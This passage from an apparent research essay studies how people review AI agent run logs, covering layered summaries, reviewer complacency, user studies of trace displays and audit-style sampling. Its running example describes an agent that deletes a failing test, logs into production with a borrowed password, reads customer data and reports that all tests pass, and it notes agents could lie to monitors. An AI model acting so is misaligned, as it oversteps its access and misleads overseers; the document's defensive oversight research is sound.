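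Part of the explanation is that people who expect to find nothing inspect less of the picture before deciding that it is clear. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, false alarms typically fall along with hits, which suggests that people also demand more evidence before they report a target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that more than a third of missed cancers in radiology result from an incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looks at the area around the cancer. A reviewer who leaves a segment closed searches incompletely in the same way.

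In the payment-service run, two of the 480 steps (0.4%) are bad. If a long series of harmless segments lowers the reviewer's chance of noticing a problem from 60% to 30%, the expected gain from opening a segment falls to 1.8 minutes. Opening it then takes more time than it is expected to save, even at the original 5%.

The comparison with pictures has limits. A reviewer reads commands and judges whether the agent was allowed to run them, which takes longer than spotting a shape. Some laboratory misses are also hasty answers that people can correct if they are allowed to change their last response. But the effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It used bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false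 alarms. Since forcing slower responses didn't help, making reviewers keep a segment open for a minimum time may not help either.

### Vague targets and second finds

The vague goal of a routine safety review may also make problems harder to notice once a reviewer opens a segment. *How did I miss that?* studies a similar problem in radiology, where a doctor looking for one condition should also report signs of others. Twelve people searched for both specific targets and targets defined only by category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when the category targets were four times as common as the specific ones. A reviewer with a short list of specific actions to look for, such as deleting a test or using a borrowed password, would therefore probably catch those actions more often than one looking for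 misconduct in general.

Radiologists also worry that after spotting one abnormality, they may overlook another in the same image, an error known as a subsequent search miss. The effect doesn't always appear. The two experiments in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found no loss of accuracy for a second target, and performance depended more on the type of target people were looking for.

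Reviewers of agent runs may also stop after finding one problem because they will send the run back anyway. That is reasonable if the other problems are coding mistakes, which the next attempt may correct, but not if the agent has already read customer data.

### Complacency after good work

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues observed something like it in a controlled study. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that participants could run. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

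Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A passing check thus had much the same effect as a reassuring overview, and the people it misled were mostly unaware that they had stopped too soon.

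In another third of the tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the error. When a silent defect came right after such a failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, and across all tasks Dissanayake and colleagues found no difference between defects before and after a visible failure. Still, the effect of a warning seems to fade very quickly. One correct result is weak evidence about the next, but it may be enough to lower the reviewer's estimate of p.

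### How often people open the next layer

Google searches offer evidence of how often people look beneath a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 US adults. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that the data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared above the results, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source link within the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one.

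Google doesn't show a summary for every search, so searches with summaries may differ from those without in other ways, and the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Also, someone who looks up a film's release date loses little if the answer is wrong and isn't paid to check it, so the 1% is a poor estimate of how often a safety reviewer would open a segment. It is a better estimate for people who ask an agent for something small and have no duty to verify the result.

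Usage data from coding agents come closer to professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Choosing not to inspect each action is different from reading only the top-level summary, though, because users make that choice before the work starts, and some may still read the result carefully afterwards.

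By default, many Claude Code users no longer have to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If users don't see the actions during the run, a review afterwards is their main chance to notice something the check let through.

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a November 2026 survey, covers the work habits of about 200 developers. Of these, 56% said they inspect code changes, but only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. This group most closely resembles paid reviewers, although people may report better habits than they have. Developers who inspect only the code changes would miss the password use at step 341.

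### Opening a section without reading it closely

Counting clicks can also overstate how much people read. In *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2003) had 20 computer science students read technical articles on a screen using three displays. The linear display showed the text from beginning to end. The overview-plus-detail display added a miniature of the whole document beside the text, with readable headings. The fisheye display, the closest to a layered summary, showed the abstract, the headings, and the first and last paragraphs of each section, and shrank the rest until the reader clicked on it.

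The students read each article, put it away, wrote an essay about it, and answered six questions about details.

| Display | Reading time | Essay grade (0 to 4) | Detail questions answered correctly (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44.4 minutes | 2.00 | 4.20 |
| Fisheye | 37.4 minutes | 1.95 | 3.42 |
| Overview plus detail | 44.5 minutes | 2.47 | 4.58 |

With the fisheye display, students saved seven minutes and wrote essays of about the same quality as with the linear one, but they learned fewer details. They expanded 90% of the sections on average, but the collapsed parts were on their screens for about 30% less time than the same parts in the other displays.

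Some of this saving was sensible, because the program had chosen reasonably well which parts to collapse in the fisheye display. Students using the other two displays also spent less time on those parts. Nine students said they disliked depending on an algorithm to decide what they could read at first, but the students as a group still followed its choices. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that people assume a collapsed section is unimportant and still think so after opening it.

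So a record of opened segments is weak evidence that someone reviewed an agent run. A log could show that the reviewer expanded "Compare query results" but not whether they read step 341. In the model, collapsing a segment may lower q as well as p, because a reader who expects little from the segment skims it.

In the overview-plus-detail study, by contrast, students answering a specific question kept exploring after finding an answer in 48% more tasks with the overview than with either of the other displays, often by clicking on the overview. The extra exploration slowed them to 7.1 minutes per question, compared with 5.9 for the linear display, and their answers were no better. 19 of the 20 students preferred the overview-plus-detail display.

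An overview that stays on screen beside the full text can therefore lead people to read more than they need to. That wastes time when the question already has an answer, but it could help in a routine safety review, where the reviewer can't know what they have missed. The effect may depend on whether the display shows the details by default or only on request. We can't tell from this experiment, because the overview display also took up more of the screen and differed from the other display in several other ways.

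### Judging a system from its top level

A simple top level can also change what people believe about the system behind it. *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested this with a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. People wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. One version of the program showed only a meter with the overall rating. The other also colored each word according to its effect on the rating.

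Before using the program, the 74 participants expected the detailed version to be slightly more accurate. After trying both, 37 preferred each version. Some found the colors distracting, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions. Others noticed errors in the colored words. One described feeling isolated, the most negative thought in the text, and saw that the program had marked "isolated" as unimportant.

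The plain meter hid such errors. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred it believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which only added up scores for individual words. Its scores were off by 16 points out of 100 on average.

A second study, with 12 students, showed that details can mislead people too. The program treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which several students thought was a mistake, although it was consistent with research linking frequent use of "I" to low mood. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a lower layer without knowing why a step was necessary may raise a false alarm about a sound step.

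Springer and Whittaker concluded that designers should start with simplified feedback and offer more on request, so that users can first form a rough idea of how the system works. This suits a writer who is curious about a mood rating, but a top level that hides errors is a serious fault when the reader's job is to find them.

Later experiments help explain when people look deeper. In *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019), 41 people each used one version of the program. Those who saw only the meter judged its accuracy almost entirely by how close its rating was to their own (the correlation between mismatch size and perceived accuracy was −0.90). Among those who also saw the colored words, the correlation was only −0.18 and could have been due to chance.

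Another 53 people saw the colored words at three points in each of two writing tasks, and the program timed how long they looked. Those whose own view differed more from the rating looked longer, by about 7% per point of difference, up to 23%. They looked longest the first time and generally less after that.

Surprise therefore made people look at details only moderately longer. The overview of the payment-service run offers little surprise, since the reviewer hoped to read "all tests pass". The participants in these studies knew their own feelings and could recognize a wrong rating, whereas a reviewer usually has no independent knowledge of what the agent did. Springer distinguishes consumer products, where hiding complexity may be fine, from medical systems, where designers may want doctors to question a prediction. A safety review is more like the medical case.

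### The case for stopping early

Reviewers usually have more than one run to check. Spending three minutes on a segment with a 5% chance of a problem has an expected gain of 3.6 minutes, so the segment would be worth opening if it were the only one. But if a segment of another run has a 15% chance, the same three minutes have an expected gain of 10.8 minutes. The reviewer should open that segment first, and may never reach the 5% one.

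Reviewers may also have to read the same work more than once. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that after asking an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. If a run goes through three rounds of corrections, a segment that takes 3 minutes to skim takes 12 minutes in total, including the first read. The amount of work to review is also growing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up.

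Many experienced users want to check on agents less often, even though they know the risk. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that adjusts how much a coding agent may do on its own, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in only at important milestones. The most common concern, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Many people don't read flat logs from start to finish, so it would also be unfair to compare a layered summary with a log read that way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. A program may be better than a person at some checks. Anthropic reports that in its tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people who reviewed each action.

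Suppose a team reads one flat log in five, and its reviewers notice 60% of the problems in the steps they read. They will find 12% of all problems. With a layered summary for every run, they will find more than that if the overview leads them to open the right segment more than 20% of the time. Under these assumptions, the summary can't help a team that already reads every log in full find more problems per run. It helps that team only if reviewers use the time they save to check runs that nobody would otherwise have checked.

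## What user studies of agent runs found

In 2026, several research groups tested whether layered displays lead reviewers to the right part of a run. They gave people real agent runs, with and without such a display, and recorded what they noticed. Each study had only 8 to 16 participants, so one person can shift a percentage noticeably. Nearly everyone found the layered displays easier to work with, but the displays clearly helped people find faults only when they already knew that the run had failed, not when they had to decide whether it had.

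### Diagnosing a failed run

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS, their display of plans, actions and operations, with 12 developers who had built multi-agent systems. They had Microsoft's Magentic-One agents answer 50 questions from GAIA, a standard test for AI assistants, and picked four runs that ended in a wrong answer. Each developer diagnosed one run with DiLLS and another with a plain chronological log, with 20 minutes for each. The developers then explained the errors they had found and proposed fixes.

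The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence in these findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

DiLLS helped most with impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice without seeing the whole run. People reading logs had to scroll back and forth to compare the plan with the operations. One experienced developer had never realized that agents could skip a task until the display showed it. Nine of the 12 participants used the status marks to decide which actions to examine, but a reviewer who does this would miss a problem inside an action marked as completed.

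Nobody had established which failures the four runs actually contained, so the averages of 3.67 and 2.25 reported failures may include false alarms. Sheng and colleagues asked for evidence for each one, which should have discouraged guessing.

The DiLLS study also measured whether developers agreed. Three people examined each run in each condition. All three named 58% of the failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. This agreement makes it less likely that the extra reports were random guesses, but people who read the same summary can make the same mistake.

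The percentages fit 7 of 12 and 2 of 10, but not the 44 and 27 individual reports that the averages imply, which suggests that Sheng and colleagues counted kinds of failure in each run. If so, the log readers as a group found nearly as many kinds (10) as the DiLLS users (12), and the main benefit of DiLLS was that each person found more of them alone.

### Finding a known bug

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) had known faults to grade participants against. The 12 participants, all computer science students or doctoral candidates, were split into two groups of six. One group read raw logs in a code editor. The other used AgentStepper, which condenses each message between the agent program, the language model and the tools into one sentence and opens the full message on request. It also lists every code change the agent made during the run.

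In two tasks, an agent had failed because of a bug in the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. Participants had 12 minutes to find each bug. Those who read logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts and those who used AgentStepper in 6 of 10, after Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the two agents. They report the difference as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.07 for the pooled attempts. Even that figure assumes that two attempts by the same person are independent.

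Part of the advantage came from extra information. In one run, a tool reported that an edit had succeeded although the edit never reached the code. AgentStepper's list of code changes exposed the contradiction, which was very hard to see in the logs alone. A flat log with the same list of changes might have helped too.

In a third task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about what an agent had done and why. The median score was about the same with AgentStepper (67%) as with the logs (64%), although average frustration across the three tasks was much lower with AgentStepper (2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4).

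### Accepting wrong answers in ordinary use

A user who gets an agent's finished answer usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies all used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Its display is already layered, since users can collapse each step of the plan into a summary or open it to see the individual actions and screenshots.

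In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and then reviewed the results. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, many of the results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

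In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Several participants investigated only if the final result looked unlikely or wrong. One described starting from the summary and clicking into it when they saw "signs of inaccuracy". An estimated ticket price gives no such sign because it looks like any other price. Another participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

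### Three kinds of top level

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, saw a question, the agent's answer and one of these summaries:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

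In the aquarium task, one requirement could be that the prices cover two adults and two children, and an assumption could be that the family doesn't live in Washington State. The full trace was always available beside the summary. Participants had to say whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm.

| Top level | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
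|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The counts are calculated from the reported percentages. Each design had its own three questions, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. After the sessions but before the analysis, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues decided to also count "impossible to confirm" as a right response for some questions.

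The extra time may explain part of the specification's success. Several participants found it confusing because it was so detached from the order of events, and one checked the whole trace. Participants turned to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. An overview that leaves the reader slightly unsatisfied may therefore lead to more checking than one that reads smoothly. Participants still ranked the specification first on average, just ahead of the citation summary, though opinions varied widely.

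### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One said they could have followed a similar process. Another found it logical that the agent had visited the website and opened the staff directory.

An agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible. It can choose the right website and open the right page, then copy the wrong number or guess a missing one. A flowchart shows the choice of website and page, both of which the reader approves, but leaves out the detail that contains the error.

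A list of subgoals has the same weakness. The payment-service agent worked through its six subgoals in the order a careful engineer would choose, so someone who judges the run by its process would approve it.

Supporting evidence could also reassure people too easily. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see relevant screenshots, and they didn't always look at every screenshot when several supported one claim. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs made the agent seem more confident than the evidence justified.

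### The controlled test

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the trace. Every requirement and assumption had links to the relevant text and screenshots, with the important parts highlighted. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red X meant something contradicted it. The comparison display had the same trace, screenshots and final summary, but none of these additions.

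Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely. Their judgments were correct 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the trace alone, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Catching a wrong answer took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the trace alone, but the confidence interval for that effect also includes zero.

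These overall percentages don't separate hits from false alarms, but the averages in the paper contain enough information to reconstruct the counts:

1. Each display had 48 judgments, on 24 correct and 24 wrong answers. The percentages correspond to 37 right judgments with the new display and 35 with the trace alone.
2. The results for the new display contain no entry for people who rejected a correct answer, so participants accepted all 24. That leaves 37 − 24 = 13 wrong answers caught.
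3. With the trace alone, people who rejected a correct answer had an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The simplest match is two people, with ratings of 1 and 2. Participants then accepted 22 correct answers, which leaves 35 − 22 = 13 wrong answers caught.

With these counts, the separate averages for time and confidence add up to the reported overall averages, so the reconstruction is very likely right.

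| | Trace alone | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from accepting two more correct answers. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

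More worryingly, people using the new display were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as in the correct ones (4.71). With the trace alone, people were much less confident in the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than in the correct ones (5.05), and a team could use that difference by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so the true size of the change in confidence is uncertain.

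### The part played by green check marks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements and chose the marks by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green check mark beside it. They suggest that these conspicuous marks may have contributed to the false confidence, but they did not test the marks separately from the rest of the display.

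The participants' comments fit this explanation. One said the check mark made the system seem 100% confident. Another accepted an answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Many checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

Many participants also used the browser to carry out the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Most users would not do this for every answer. Several participants said they would want a much lighter check in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

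More accurate marks would solve only part of the problem. In the payment-service run, "all tests pass" would still correctly get a green check mark, even though the agent had deleted a failing test. The list of assumptions is more likely to reveal the deletion, for example with the entry "assumed that the failing test was out of date".

### Taking part during the run

Another approach is to involve people before the agent has finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an Excel agent that works in steps and pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas or made a decision that affects later steps. The user sees an explanation and the formula, and can ask questions, correct that step alone or try an alternative before the agent continues.

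Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with Pista and another with a version of the same agent that lacked these features. That version made all its changes at once and then gave a summary.

| Measure | Pista | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Depth of the user's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |

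The finished spreadsheets were about equally good. The count of issues includes some that the tool detected instead of the user, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it. The difference was clearest when participants explained what the agent had done and why. People who had followed the steps gave significantly fuller explanations, measured by how many times they mentioned a procedure, mechanism, formula, error or specific cell.

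Participants also trusted the agent more. One said that because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another kept checking by hand and still trusted Pista more. On average, the work was hardly any better, so it did little to justify the extra trust.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires users to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. Their experiment can't establish this, because it compared participation with a single summary, not with a well-designed layered review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* mentions another comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. In that comparison, the method had more effect on how often users were exposed to problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

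Users who take part in a run can stop a harmful action before it happens. If the payment-service agent had paused before logging in to the production system, the user could have stopped it from reading customer data. A reviewer who finds step 341 afterwards can only deal with the consequences. But taking part requires someone to be available throughout the run, and many people use agents precisely to avoid that.

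### Finding one's way around a run

Other recent studies measured how easily people could navigate a run, not whether they caught its faults. Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review two agent runs on their own research questions. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas, which shows the agent's decisions as a tree, and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer.

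Both versions contained the options the agent had postponed or ruled out, but in the ordinary workspace people had to pick them out of a long narration. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Perceived workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. The way the same information was arranged therefore affected people's experience. But these are participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues say they don't establish that verification accuracy improved.

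Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is how a lower level is supposed to correct an overview, but it is a single anecdote. Most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the other views of the results on their own.

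In the *AgentGUI* study (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts about agent runs, such as how the agent spent its time and which files it produced. With AgentGUI, which offers several views at different levels of detail, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right. With an existing dashboard, they took 145 seconds and got 80% right, though one very low score accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The researchers also told participants where to find the relevant information. A reviewer looking for unknown problems has no such directions and no precise question to answer.

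Other tools have been tested less thoroughly. Yan and colleagues evaluated InconLens, which compares repeated runs, with a case study and expert interviews. Participants in a preliminary study of *TraceView* (2026) liked going from an overview to details and found runs easier to scan there than in raw logs, but a larger study is still to come. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues report that people understood coding runs and diagnosed errors better with a visual trace than with conventional logs. The 12 experienced users they interviewed beforehand doubted summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on actions that users could verify.

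### Why the results differ

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Display tested | Participants | Task | Compared with | Known to have failed? | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | 12 developers | Diagnose a run | Chronological log | Yes | 3.67 reported, against 2.25 |
| AgentStepper | 12 students and doctoral candidates | Find a bug | Raw logs | Yes | 6 of 10, against 2 of 12 |
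| Trace with specification | 12 employees | Accept or reject an answer | Trace alone | No | 13 of 24 with both |
| Pista | 16 students and analysts | Complete a spreadsheet task | Summary afterwards | No | 2.12 issues, against 1.75 |
| Atlas | 14 researchers | Make sense of a research run | Chat and document viewer | No | Not measured |
| AgentGUI | 8 people | Look up facts | Existing dashboard | Does not apply | Not measured |

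Someone who knows that a run failed has a reason to keep opening details until they understand the failure. The overview only has to show them where to look, and a mark such as "failed" does that well. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer also uses the overview to decide whether to check the details at all. A clear, orderly overview can then do harm by making further checking seem unnecessary.

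The studies also counted different things. Every run in the DiLLS study had a wrong answer, so a participant who said only "this run failed" would have been right every time. In Microsoft's controlled test, a participant needed to find just one serious fault to reject an answer, and finding more would not have improved the score. The same display could therefore raise the number of faults people report from two to four without changing any decision to accept or reject an answer. The additional faults are valuable to a developer who wants to repair an agent, but matter much less to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer.

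How well a summary helps people find a fault also depends on the kind of fault. DiLLS and the flowchart both summarize the agent's process, yet DiLLS did well and the flowchart had the lowest detection rate of the three designs. These results are compatible because an overview of the process can expose a poor plan or a skipped action, but is much less useful for finding one bad step in a good plan. A list of requirements directs attention to the result, but only to whether it meets the listed conditions.

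These explanations are plausible but untested. No study has given the same displays to people who know that a run failed and to people who don't.

### Problems that none of the studies tested

The runs in these studies were far shorter than the ones that most need a layered summary. Those in the Atlas study lasted 84 minutes, which is long for this research, and participants had about 20 minutes to review each one. Nobody has tested how well people review a run that lasted days, or how well they stay attentive during a four-hour review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

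Faults were also unusually common. Half of the answers in Microsoft's controlled test were wrong, as were all the runs in the DiLLS study. People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so the detection rate in routine reviews may be lower than 13 in 24.

None of these experiments tested misconduct that an agent tried to hide. The faults were mostly ordinary mistakes, and participants in Microsoft's studies could often find them by checking the answer on the web. A web check would not reveal what happened at step 341. Concealment could also make the summary wrong, because the marks in Microsoft's test followed the agent's own account. An agent that lied about meeting a requirement would have received a green check mark for it.

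Nobody has isolated the effect of depth, meaning the number of levels, because each new display changed several things at once, such as the wording, layout, links, highlights and sometimes the information itself. To measure depth alone, researchers would have to present the same text in one, two and three levels and compare hits and false alarms. Until someone does, designers have to rely on the older menu experiments when choosing how many levels to use.

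## Deciding which parts must be opened

In Microsoft's studies of finished agent answers, several participants looked into the details only when the result seemed wrong. Nothing seems wrong in the ordinary overview of the payment-service run, so a reviewer who works that way would approve it. Reviewers, and the managers who set rules for them, therefore need a way to choose segments that doesn't depend on suspicion. One such procedure is:

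1. Open every segment that contains an action of a risky type. A program finds these in the tool logs, not in the summaries.
2. Check the overview's main claims against the raw steps.
3. Open a random sample of the remaining segments.
4. Record which segments somebody read and which nobody did.

### Actions to open every time

The list should cover actions that can do harm even when the work succeeds. For most software tasks, these include deleting files that existed before the run, using passwords, changing tests or permissions, and communicating with anyone outside the project.

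The program searches the logs because a summary can leave out an action or make it sound innocent. When an agent acts through its own scripts, the program also searches the operating system's records.

Suppose the list matches six of the 40 segments. The agent changed tests in four of them, including "Fix failing tests", which contains the deletion. It downloaded the new library from an outside server in the fifth. The sixth is "Compare query results", which contains the production login at step 341. At six minutes per segment, the reviewer can read all six in 36 minutes.

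Four of the six contain nothing wrong, which is an acceptable number of false alarms here. But if the list included every file edit, it would match nearly every segment and save no time. A manager can narrow a rule that keeps producing harmless matches, for example by exempting downloads from an approved server. The agent's own explanation should never be enough to remove a match.

### Checking the overview's claims

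For each claim that affects the decision, the reviewer opens the steps that would show if it were false. For "all tests pass", the reviewer checks the output of the last test run and the number of tests that existed before the agent started. For "checked the service against realistic data", the reviewer opens the steps in which the agent obtained the data, which lead to step 341.

The second check is about how the agent got its result, which can matter even when the result is right. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology lab where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the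 automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team noticed the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

Some checks are much quicker than reading. In another task at the same lab, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look right even when the labels are wrong. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without visibly changing the plot.

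### How much a random sample finds

Suppose first that a reviewer has no list and opens n of the N segments at random. If b segments are bad, the chance of opening at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all n segments are sound ones. With 2 bad segments among 40 and 10 opened, the first bad segment stays closed with probability 30/40, and the second then stays closed with probability 29/39. This gives

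$$P = 1 - \frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} = 0.44$$

Opening 20 segments raises the chance to 76%. To reach 95%, the reviewer has to open 31, which takes over three hours.

Opening a bad segment isn't enough, because the reviewer also has to notice the problem. A random ten include exactly one bad segment with probability 0.385 and both with probability 0.058. If the reviewer notices each problem 60% of the time, the chance of noticing at least one is

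$$0.385 \times 0.60 + 0.058 \times (1 - 0.40^2) = 0.28$$

The table compares random samples with a review that opens the six listed segments first and then four random ones.

| Segments opened | Time | At least one bad segment opened | At least one problem noticed | Both problems noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 1 hour | 44% | 28% | 2% |
| 20 at random | 2 hours | 76% | 51% | 9% |
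| 31 at random | 3.1 hours | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| All 40 | 4 hours | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| 6 from the list, 4 at random | 1 hour | 100% | 84% | 36% |

With the list, the reviewer does as well in one hour as they would in four hours of reading everything, because the list includes both bad segments. Knowing why a segment is on the list could improve the result further, because it gives the reviewer something specific to look for.

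The list won't always be this good. Suppose it has no rule for logins, so it matches only five segments and misses step 341. The reviewer fills the rest of the hour with five random segments from the other 35. The chance of opening the one that contains step 341 is 5/35, or 14%, and the chance of both opening it and noticing the problem is 9%.

That is poor protection for a single run, but the chance of catching a problem grows over many runs. If the agent borrows a password in 30 such runs, reviewers have a 93% chance of noticing it at least once, and somebody can then add the missing rule. So a team that reviews many runs should keep sampling even if the samples rarely reveal a problem. Anthropic's reviewers read random interactions as well as cited ones, though only for users whose summaries already look suspicious.

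### What financial auditors do

Auditors have the same problem with a company's accounts, which contain too many entries to check individually. In the United States, auditors of public companies follow *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from their regulator, the PCAOB. Several of its rules also apply to agent runs.

| Rule for auditors | In the payment-service run |
|---|---|
| Examine every item for which sampling is too risky, and keep these items out of the sample | Open the six listed segments, then sample from the other 34 |
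| Give every other item a chance of selection | Don't exclude segments because their labels look harmless |
| Consider sorting items into similar groups and sampling each group | Draw some segments from every subgoal |
| If the record for a sampled control is missing, ordinarily count it as a failure | Count a segment with missing logs as a problem instead of replacing it |
| To find omitted items, sample from a source that would include them | Pick entries from the database's own access log and look for them in the trace |
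| Respond more broadly to fraud than to error | After finding the production login, look for other misconduct |

The standard lets auditors select items either haphazardly or by random numbers. Reviewers of agent runs shouldn't select haphazardly, because someone picking "any four" from a list of names will still be influenced by the names. A program should draw a random sample only after the run has ended, so that the agent can't know which segments a person will read.

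The greatest difference is that auditors sample to find out whether the error rate is tolerable. According to the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The arithmetic supports this, since a true rate of 5% would produce 60 error-free items less than 5% of the time. The total number of items hardly matters unless it is very small, so 60 segments would also be enough for a run with 4,000.

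A safety reviewer can't tolerate even one theft of customer data, and random sampling can't rule out such a rare and serious act. If 2 of 4,000 segments are bad, a random sample of 60 has only about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can still show that an agent's routine work is mostly sound.

According to the standard, auditors may also overlook an error in a document they examine, but good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems too optimistic for agent runs, because people often miss rare targets in visual searches.

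### Keeping a record of what nobody read

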